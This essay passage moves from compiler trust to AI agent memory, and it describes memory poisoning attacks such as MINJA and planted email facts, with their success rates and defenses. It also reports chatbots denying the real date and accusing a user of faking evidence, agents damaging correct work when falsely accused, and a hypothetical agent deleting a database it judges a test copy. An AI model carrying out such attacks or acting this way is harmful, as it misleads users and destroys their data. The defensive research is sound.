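The compiler's source code is now clean, but compiling it with the installed compiler produces another corrupt compiler. Someone could read every line of source code for the compiler and the login program without finding anything wrong.

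The anchors described above do not help if the attack came early enough. Rolling back restores a copy of the corrupt compiler. A root of trust finds a matching fingerprint, because the official version was already corrupt when its fingerprint was recorded. A signed log of the source code can contain only clean text. Even the pumps may follow the wrong rules if this compiler translated their program.

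The computer scientist David A. Wheeler's reply was to bring in a second compiler that other people had built independently. His method, diverse double-compiling, has three steps:

1. Translate the suspect compiler's source code with the independent compiler. The result will probably have different machine code from the suspect compiler, but it should behave in the same way if both match the source.
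2. Use that result to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was compiled from its own source code, the two binaries should be identical. If it contains Thompson's alteration, they will differ, unless the second compiler contains a matching alteration. The second compiler can have other faults, as long as they do not affect this test. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, since even a harmless date stamp could cause a mismatch.

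A match shows that the compiler corresponds to its source code. The source could still be harmful, but reading it is a worthwhile check again. The test is weaker if both compilers descend from the same older program, because they may share errors.

### Actions that are safe by default

An agent that has no belief, copy or tool it can trust may still have an action that is safe whatever is true. Engineers build such actions into machines such as trains, many of which use air pressure to hold the brakes off, so that a burst pipe stops the train. Stopping is a good default because a stationary train is usually safe. An aircraft cannot safely stop in flight, and even a train may be safer if it keeps going when it catches fire in a tunnel.

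The usual fallbacks are taking a reversible step, asking someone, and waiting. An agent can undo a reversible step when it learns more, so a mistake does limited harm. Asking gives the agent access to someone else's records, which may be reliable even if its own are not. Waiting or abstaining keeps the agent's options open, but only if the situation isn't getting worse.

Suppose all the temperature gauges on a chemical tank have failed. The tank is probably fine, but it may be overheating. The engineer can wait for someone to repair the gauges, ask a chemist who will take half an hour to answer, turn on full cooling, or drain the tank and lose the batch.

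| Action | Tank is fine | Tank is overheating |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Ask the chemist first | −1 | −60 |
| Turn on full cooling | −5 | −10 |
| Drain the tank | −40 | −40 |

Waiting has the highest expected value only if she thinks the probability that the tank is overheating is below about 2.4%. Between 2.4% and 7.4% she should ask, and above that she should turn on the cooling. If she cannot defend any particular estimate, cooling is still a reasonable choice, because its worst result is only −10. Waiting is the option that could lose 100, although it seems the most cautious because it changes nothing. Draining the tank is never the best choice here, and she could not reverse it. She can also turn on the cooling and then call the chemist, so that the tank isn't left to overheat while she asks.

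Her belief that cooling does little harm is also a record, and she may have no time to check it once the gauges have failed. She should therefore choose and test the default beforehand, while she can still measure the results. She should also consider who might want to trigger it. If the plant always responds to failed gauges by cooling the tank, a saboteur can slow production just by disabling the gauges. Someone should therefore investigate each time the plant uses the default, and decide when it is safe to stop.

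## How AI agents handle false, outdated and doubted records

The engineer can walk to the pump room and check, but an AI agent often has only text to go on. It consists of a language model, which is a program trained to continue text, and software that lets the model search the web, send messages or run other programs. In most current agents, the model does not change with use, so its memory is a collection of notes, and anything it needs to know about last week's work has to reach it as text.

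### From conversation to stored memory

A model's context is the text it can take in at once. In the agents that Zhu and colleagues study, the context contains the instructions, the user's question, and everything the agent has thought, done and observed since. The context is limited in length, and the model's reasoning gets worse as it fills with old search results and failed attempts. Developers therefore replace parts of it with summaries and move other material to a separate store, which the agent can search later.

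*MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of attacks on agent memory, puts agents through a repeating cycle:

1. A session begins with a fresh context. The software searches the store and places what it finds before the user's request.
2. The agent works on the task.
3. The software gathers the request, the agent's messages and actions, the results and the final answer into one record.
4. The memory system turns this record into stored entries, for example by extracting facts, rewriting them or merging them with older ones.

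The designers leave retrieved memories out of the new record. Otherwise the agent would save another copy of an old entry each time it used one, and could later mistake the copies for independent evidence.

Errors can enter at every step. When an agent writes a memory, it may turn an ambiguous observation into a firm conclusion. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tries an online service several times, gets no reply, and records that the service has failed. The service may only have been busy, but the agent now avoids it, so it never makes the observation that would correct the mistake.

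Deleting and summarising can remove something that matters later. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Heuristics* that many systems delete entries by simple rules, such as removing the oldest or those least similar to the current topic. A user's early instruction may look irrelevant for weeks and then become essential. They propose estimating both the long-term value of each change to the store and the uncertainty of that estimate, and blocking risky deletions. They do not test this framework.

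Searching causes errors too, because most systems look for entries that resemble the question. A question about travelling to work will match an old note about cycling better than a recent one about a broken leg. Finally, an agent can retrieve the right entry and still not act on it.

### Memories that have gone out of date

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice that a memory is out of date when nobody tells them. In one example, a user says they cycle to work every day, then months later mentions having broken a leg. Cycling doesn't come up in the second message, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

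This is the harder of two kinds of conflict in the test, because a change in one fact affects another. In the easier kind, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user says they live in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in a new flat in Portland.

The researchers wrote 400 such conflicts with the help of a language model, and human experts reviewed them. They placed the two messages in long histories of unrelated conversation, up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They then asked three questions about each conflict. For the cyclist, these were:

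- Does the user still commute by bicycle?
- Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan for the bicycle?
- Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

The first asks about the old memory directly, the second assumes it is still true, and the third gives no hint. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall. Its context contained the whole history, including the newer message, so it didn't have to retrieve anything. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Both models date from early 2026, so later ones may do better.

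The table compares Gemini with CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues designed.

| System and kind of conflict | Direct question | False assumption | No hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, linked facts | 69% | 14% | 55% |
| CUPMem, same fact | 91% | 78% | 32% |
| CUPMem, linked facts | 89% | 75% | 43% |

When asked directly, Gemini usually answered that the memory was out of date, but it went along with a user who assumed the memory was still current. This is a serious weakness in an assistant, because people who forget to mention a change often phrase their requests as if nothing had changed.

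Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, an existing memory system that does search a store. For the first two kinds of question, it retrieved the newer evidence 77.5% of the time. But on direct questions, it ranked the old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and the newer evidence first in 5.2%. Even when LightMem had retrieved the newer evidence, it wrongly answered 56.1% of direct questions and 99.0% of questions with a false assumption.

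Part of the problem arose when LightMem stored the newer message. The three stored entries closest to that message included the old entry 60.5% of the time, but LightMem classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. It therefore resolved about 2% of the conflicts at that stage and left the other old entries stored beside the new ones.

CUPMem deals with conflicts as soon as a new message arrives. It keeps, retires or replaces each affected memory, or marks the matter as unknown, and it looks for other facts that the change might affect. With the same underlying model, GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. CUPMem did much worse than Gemini on questions with no hint, though it used a weaker model. The test contains only outdated memories, so a high score does not show that a system keeps memories that are still true.

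Correcting a memory may not be enough if the agent has already made a plan from the old one. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) looked for this in 30 runs of a multi-agent task in which a requirement changed. In 15 runs, the agent carrying out the plan had the new requirement but followed the old plan and took the wrong action. In another 10, it acted correctly despite the old plan. The researchers chose this measure after inspecting the runs. They had originally planned to count the runs in which the agent still held the old requirement, but there were only three, well below their threshold of 15. The result is therefore more a reason for further tests than a reliable estimate.

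### When the date is wrong

To replace older information with newer information, an agent needs to know which is newer. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) studied what happens when the dates are misleading. They gave four small Qwen3 models a stored note and a current source that disagreed. In one case, the note put a meeting in Room A while the calendar correctly showed Room B.

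When the note was plainly old, the three larger versions ignored it and chose the right room. The researchers then made the note look more and more current. The largest version followed the most misleading note every time, while the smallest followed it 63% of the time.

A date one day later than the calendar's was enough to cause the jump. A separate check confirmed that the larger models read the dates correctly. They followed a sensible rule, that later information replaces earlier information, but the rule misled them because the date was false.

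The researchers also varied four features of the note independently. The table shows how many percentage points two of the changes added to the rate at which each model followed the note.

| Change to the note | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Later date than the current source | +26 | +56 |
| Official-sounding source | +13 | +14 |

Removing the label that identified the text as notes also misled every model, by 23 to 39 points. Placing the note first misled the smallest model but slightly helped the two largest.

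In another part of the study, the models had only an outdated note to go on, and they followed it in 92% to 100% of cases. They had to choose one of three answers and had no evidence for the other two, so this result is less worrying than it sounds. An agent that could ask the user would have had a better option.

These models are far smaller than those in leading commercial agents, and they read the calendar entry as text rather than operating a real calendar. The experiment still shows that being better at reading labels can make an agent easier to mislead with a false one.

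### Changing an agent's notes during a task

Zhu and colleagues' agent saves its plan and "verified facts" and can then clear the rest of its context. The researchers tested how well it notices errors in these notes by altering entries by hand in runs that had otherwise succeeded. The study is qualitative and does not report how often the agent behaved in each way it describes.

When the researchers changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the altered version to the end without objection, because it had not yet gathered any evidence to compare the plan with. When they changed a fact several steps after the agent had established it, the agent often noticed, because the original search results were still in its context. When they changed a fact from before the agent cleared its context, the agent never recovered.

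Zhu and colleagues call the last kind of change undetectable in principle. That is true if the agent only reasons from the information it has left. An agent with a web browser could look the fact up again, but it would first need a reason to suspect that fact among all the others.

Agents that are struggling with a task may be the least able to correct themselves. Runs that ended in a wrong answer cleared the context about twice as often as successful ones. The researchers think this is mainly because difficult tasks produce more clutter, but each time an agent clears its context, it also loses the evidence behind its notes.

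*StateWise* (2026) compared agents on 150 cases with a correct memory, a corrupted one, or none in its place. A single corrupted entry made agents less likely to finish the task and led to unsafe actions. Removing the entry reduced the harm but left agents without information they needed, so deleting a doubtful note is not always better.

The researchers' own system tries to diagnose and repair the memory before the agent acts. Starting from corrupted memories, it scored 93.3% on task outcomes with no unsafe actions. Agents that had correct memories all along scored 80.7%, so the system was probably also fixing mistakes unrelated to the corruption.

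### Planted memories

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false content in an agent's memory so that the agent will act on it later. The attacker may not need direct access to the memory, because the agent writes to it after reading emails, web pages and messages from users. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* identifies four channels through which false content can enter and nine weaknesses that leave those channels open.

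*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that works through ordinary requests. The attacker is a normal user of an agent whose memory several people share. The attacker's requests lead the agent to store misleading entries, which it may later retrieve when helping someone else. In the original tests, the attack got these entries stored more than 95% of the time. On most datasets, the stored entries then produced the attacker's intended result more than 70% of the time.

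In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) suspected that these figures depended on the memory being nearly empty. They tested an agent that answers questions about health records, using 50 versions of an attack meant to make it confuse one patient with another. The agent's memory started either empty or with six genuine entries, two of them about the patient concerned.

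| Model | Attack success, empty memory | Attack success, six genuine entries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.94% | 0% |

The two models resisted the attack in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, the injection success rate fell from 100% to 26.67% because genuine entries about the patient crowded the false ones out of the search results. With Llama, the rate stayed close to 100%, but the model followed the pattern of the genuine examples. Increasing the number of attack messages from two to four made no significant difference.

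The study used one pair of patients, one question and two fairly small models. A patient with no genuine entries in the agent's memory might get much less protection. The results show that MINJA's success rates depend heavily on what is already in memory, but they don't give a general estimate of the risk.

An attacker may not need an account. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, studied agents that read a user's email and save what they learn. An outsider can send a message with false information, such as a false new address for a colleague, and the agent may use it weeks later when the user asks it to write to that colleague. Across five agents and four models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted items, and about 60% of these attacks later affected what the agents did.

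The delay makes such attacks hard to notice. *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, an article by a University of Calgary researcher in Homeland Security Newswire, describes a study of 2,614 simulated sequences of attack steps. The study covered four types of attack, including gradual drift and false memories that take effect only when a particular trigger appears. Those two could pass tests that examined each step separately, because their effects showed only in later interactions. Because the sequences were simulated, their number does not indicate how often such attacks happen in practice.

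Screening entries before the agent stores them helps in some cases. The MINJA researchers asked a model to look for signs of their attack. It scored 131 out of 135 on one set of health records but found no malicious entries in two other kinds of agent. Sunil and colleagues gave each entry a trust score and found that a strict threshold could reject every entry, while a loose one let subtle attacks through.

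One proposed defense is to lower an entry's trust score as it ages, so that planted entries gradually lose influence. The MINJA researchers had already pointed out that an attacker can avoid this by planting the entry just before the victim uses the agent. Torres and colleagues used a policy to decide what the agent saves, then screened memories again when the agent retrieved them. They report that this greatly reduced successful attacks while agents stayed useful.

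### Storing several conclusions with scores

Liao and colleagues think that agents make lasting mistakes partly because they store one conclusion and discard the alternatives. Their system, BeliefMem, stores each conclusion with a score between 0 and 1. When the agent looks something up, it sees all the stored candidates with their scores. If new evidence supports a conclusion already in memory, its score rises:

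new score = 1 − (1 − old score) × (1 − strength of the new evidence),

up to a maximum of 0.99. A new conclusion starts between 0.7 and 0.9. If an observation supports a competing conclusion instead, the score falls to 0.25, whatever it was before. The system also keeps the earlier score as history.

Suppose the agent rates each failed attempt to reach a service as evidence of strength 0.6 that the service is down, and each successful attempt as evidence of strength 0.8 that it is working.

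| Latest observation | "The service is down" | "The service is working" |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 0.70 | not stored |
| Second failure | 0.88 | not stored |
| Third failure | 0.95 | not stored |
| Success | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Another failure | 0.70 | 0.25 |

A single success makes the agent reconsider, and the losing conclusion stays visible. But the formula treats the three failures as independent, although one brief outage could have caused them all. The fall to 0.25 is also much steeper than Bayes' rule would usually require. If the agent were 95% sure that the service was down, and then saw evidence four times as likely if the service was working, its credence should fall only to about 0.83. With BeliefMem's rule, the leading conclusion can change after every contrary observation, and a forger could demote a well-supported memory with a single false report.

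Liao and colleagues say that the scores are not calibrated probabilities, so conclusions with a score of 0.9 need not be true 90% of the time. The engineer needed a credence of 0.91 before starting the pump. An agent in her position would first have to find out how often conclusions with a given score are true.

BeliefMem nevertheless did well in tests. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, it completed 59.9% of tasks using half the available memories, compared with 54.0% for the best rival and 22.4% for an agent without memory. Using all the memories helped in familiar rooms but hurt in unfamiliar ones, and the average fell slightly to 58.7%. When the researchers planted false conclusions, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory with single conclusions, taking 4.75 steps on average per correction.

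### Recording where a memory came from

Provenance, the recorded origin of a memory, can show an agent whether an address came from the user or from a stranger's email, which a score of 0.8 does not.

According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security company Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with a record of where it came from, what type of source that was, whether the user had confirmed it, and a risk score. The score would rise if the memory contained a rule for the agent's future behaviour or introduced an unfamiliar contact or supplier. The system would be stricter about payment details and security contacts, whatever their source. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* adds that the system could then reject a risky memory, isolate it, mark it as untrusted or ask the user about it. Neither article reports a test of how well this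 works.

A label can also lead the agent back to the evidence. Zhu and colleagues suggest saving each fact with a pointer to its source, so that the agent can fetch the source again after clearing its context. A similar pointer could have helped the agents in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, whose plans had no direct link to the memory of the requirement behind them. With that link, a plan could have been marked as out of date when its requirement changed.

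*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) studies agents that can read both the general lessons drawn from earlier runs and the records of those runs. Agents may use the records to confirm a plan, fill in a detail that the lesson leaves open, or learn something new. The researchers distinguish facts about the earlier run from facts that also hold now. An agent can use the record of last month's pump inspection to confirm what the inspector found, but the pump may have failed since.

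Hu and Ramachandran found that adding information about the notes improved accuracy in all four models they tested, especially the two largest. Accuracy was close to perfect in all four when the software settled the conflict before the model received the notes. That result assumes that the software already has a way to identify the correct record.

Their experiment with false dates also shows that the software should record when and through which channel each email arrived. If the agent instead copies the date and source given in an email into memory, a forger can choose both. Signed logs can then protect the software's labels from later changes.

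### Holding contradictions for confirmation

The Forcepoint proposal also covers conflicting entries. If a new memory names a different official travel provider from the stored one, the system keeps the old entry and holds the new one until the user confirms it.

Asking the user works for both genuine changes and forgeries, because the user can quickly confirm a new address or reject it if they haven't moved. But the system has to notice the conflict first. LightMem rarely marked an old entry for updating even when it had found the match, and the conflicts in Chao and colleagues' work contain no explicit contradiction to search for.

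The rule also favours whichever entry came first. If a forger names a provider before the user has chosen one, the false entry contradicts no existing record, and the system may later hold back the genuine name. CUPMem has the opposite weakness because it lets newer evidence retire older memories without confirmation. This helps when a user's life has changed, but it would also let a convincing false update replace a true record.

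| Remedy | With an outdated memory | With a planted memory |
|---|---|---|
| Let newer evidence replace older | Corrects it if the system notices the conflict | May replace a true record with a false one |
| Store several conclusions with scores | Keeps the old conclusion but lowers its score | Keeps the true conclusion visible, but repeated forgeries can outscore it |
| Record the origin | Shows how old it is | Shows that an outsider supplied it, if the software wrote the label |
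| Hold contradictions for the user | Corrects it after a short delay | Stops it if a true entry was there first |

These remedies can work together. An agent could accept a new restaurant preference from any source, but ask the user to confirm a change of bank details that arrives by email before accepting it. Wang and colleagues' checking rule supports treating the two differently, because a mistake about bank details would cost far more.

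Anthropic gives similar advice in its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to think and behave. It asks Claude to match its trust in an information channel to how secure the channel is, and never to assume that any channel is completely secure. A channel that only Claude can write to is usually safer than one that users can write to, but its security also depends on how easily someone could influence it and whether Claude can inspect it. If another AI agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody gave approval, not as the approval itself.

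The constitution leaves Claude to judge how secure a channel is. Because the document describes what Anthropic wants, it is not evidence of how Claude behaves when someone tampers with its memory.

### Doubting something true

An agent can also reject a correct record. This happens with the current date because a language model learns from text that ends at some point, while people use the model for months or years afterwards.

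In February 2023, a user posted screenshots of Microsoft's Bing chatbot insisting that the year was 2022. When he said that his phone showed 2023, the chatbot suggested that the phone was wrong. In November 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a similar conversation with Google's Gemini 3, which denied that it was 2025. When he showed it news articles and images, it accused him of trying to trick it with fakes. He then realised that he had not turned on its search tool. Once he did, the model checked the date and accepted it. These anecdotes don't show how common the problem is.

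Bayes' rule shows why a model should not assume that the current year is the last one in its training text. Suppose the text ends in December 2024, the developer releases the model six months later, and people use it for a year. Every conversation with users then takes place between the middle of 2025 and the middle of 2026. The model would have no memories of 2025 whether the year was 2024 or 2025, so their absence is not evidence for 2024. Given the release dates, the model should favour a later year even before a user mentions the date, and should consider a user's statement that it is 2025 likely to be true.

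Suspicion can also lead an agent to undo good work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that have done a task correctly and are then falsely accused of making a mistake. Some damaged their work even after fully using the evidence that it was right.

The doubt can come from the agent's own notes. In one case, an earlier note marked a correct stock allocation as doubtful and in need of a check against another system, which the agent could not reach. The model, Hy3, left the figures alone and opened a high-priority ticket for the check. This was sensible because the note showed only that the check had not been done, which was no reason to change the figures.

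It is more dangerous for an agent to doubt whether the systems it controls are real. An agent has some reason to doubt this, since developers often test agents in simulated environments. In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to be especially careful before concluding that a situation is unreal, and to consider what would be at stake if it were real.

Suppose an agent is 95% confident that a database is a test copy. Deleting it would save a little effort, worth 1, but would cause a loss of 100 if the database were real. The expected value of deleting it is 0.95 − 5, or about −4, so the agent should leave it alone. It would need to be more than 99% confident before deletion made sense. It would also need evidence that distinguishes a test copy from a real database. Customer names that look made up may be weak evidence if real databases sometimes contain them too.
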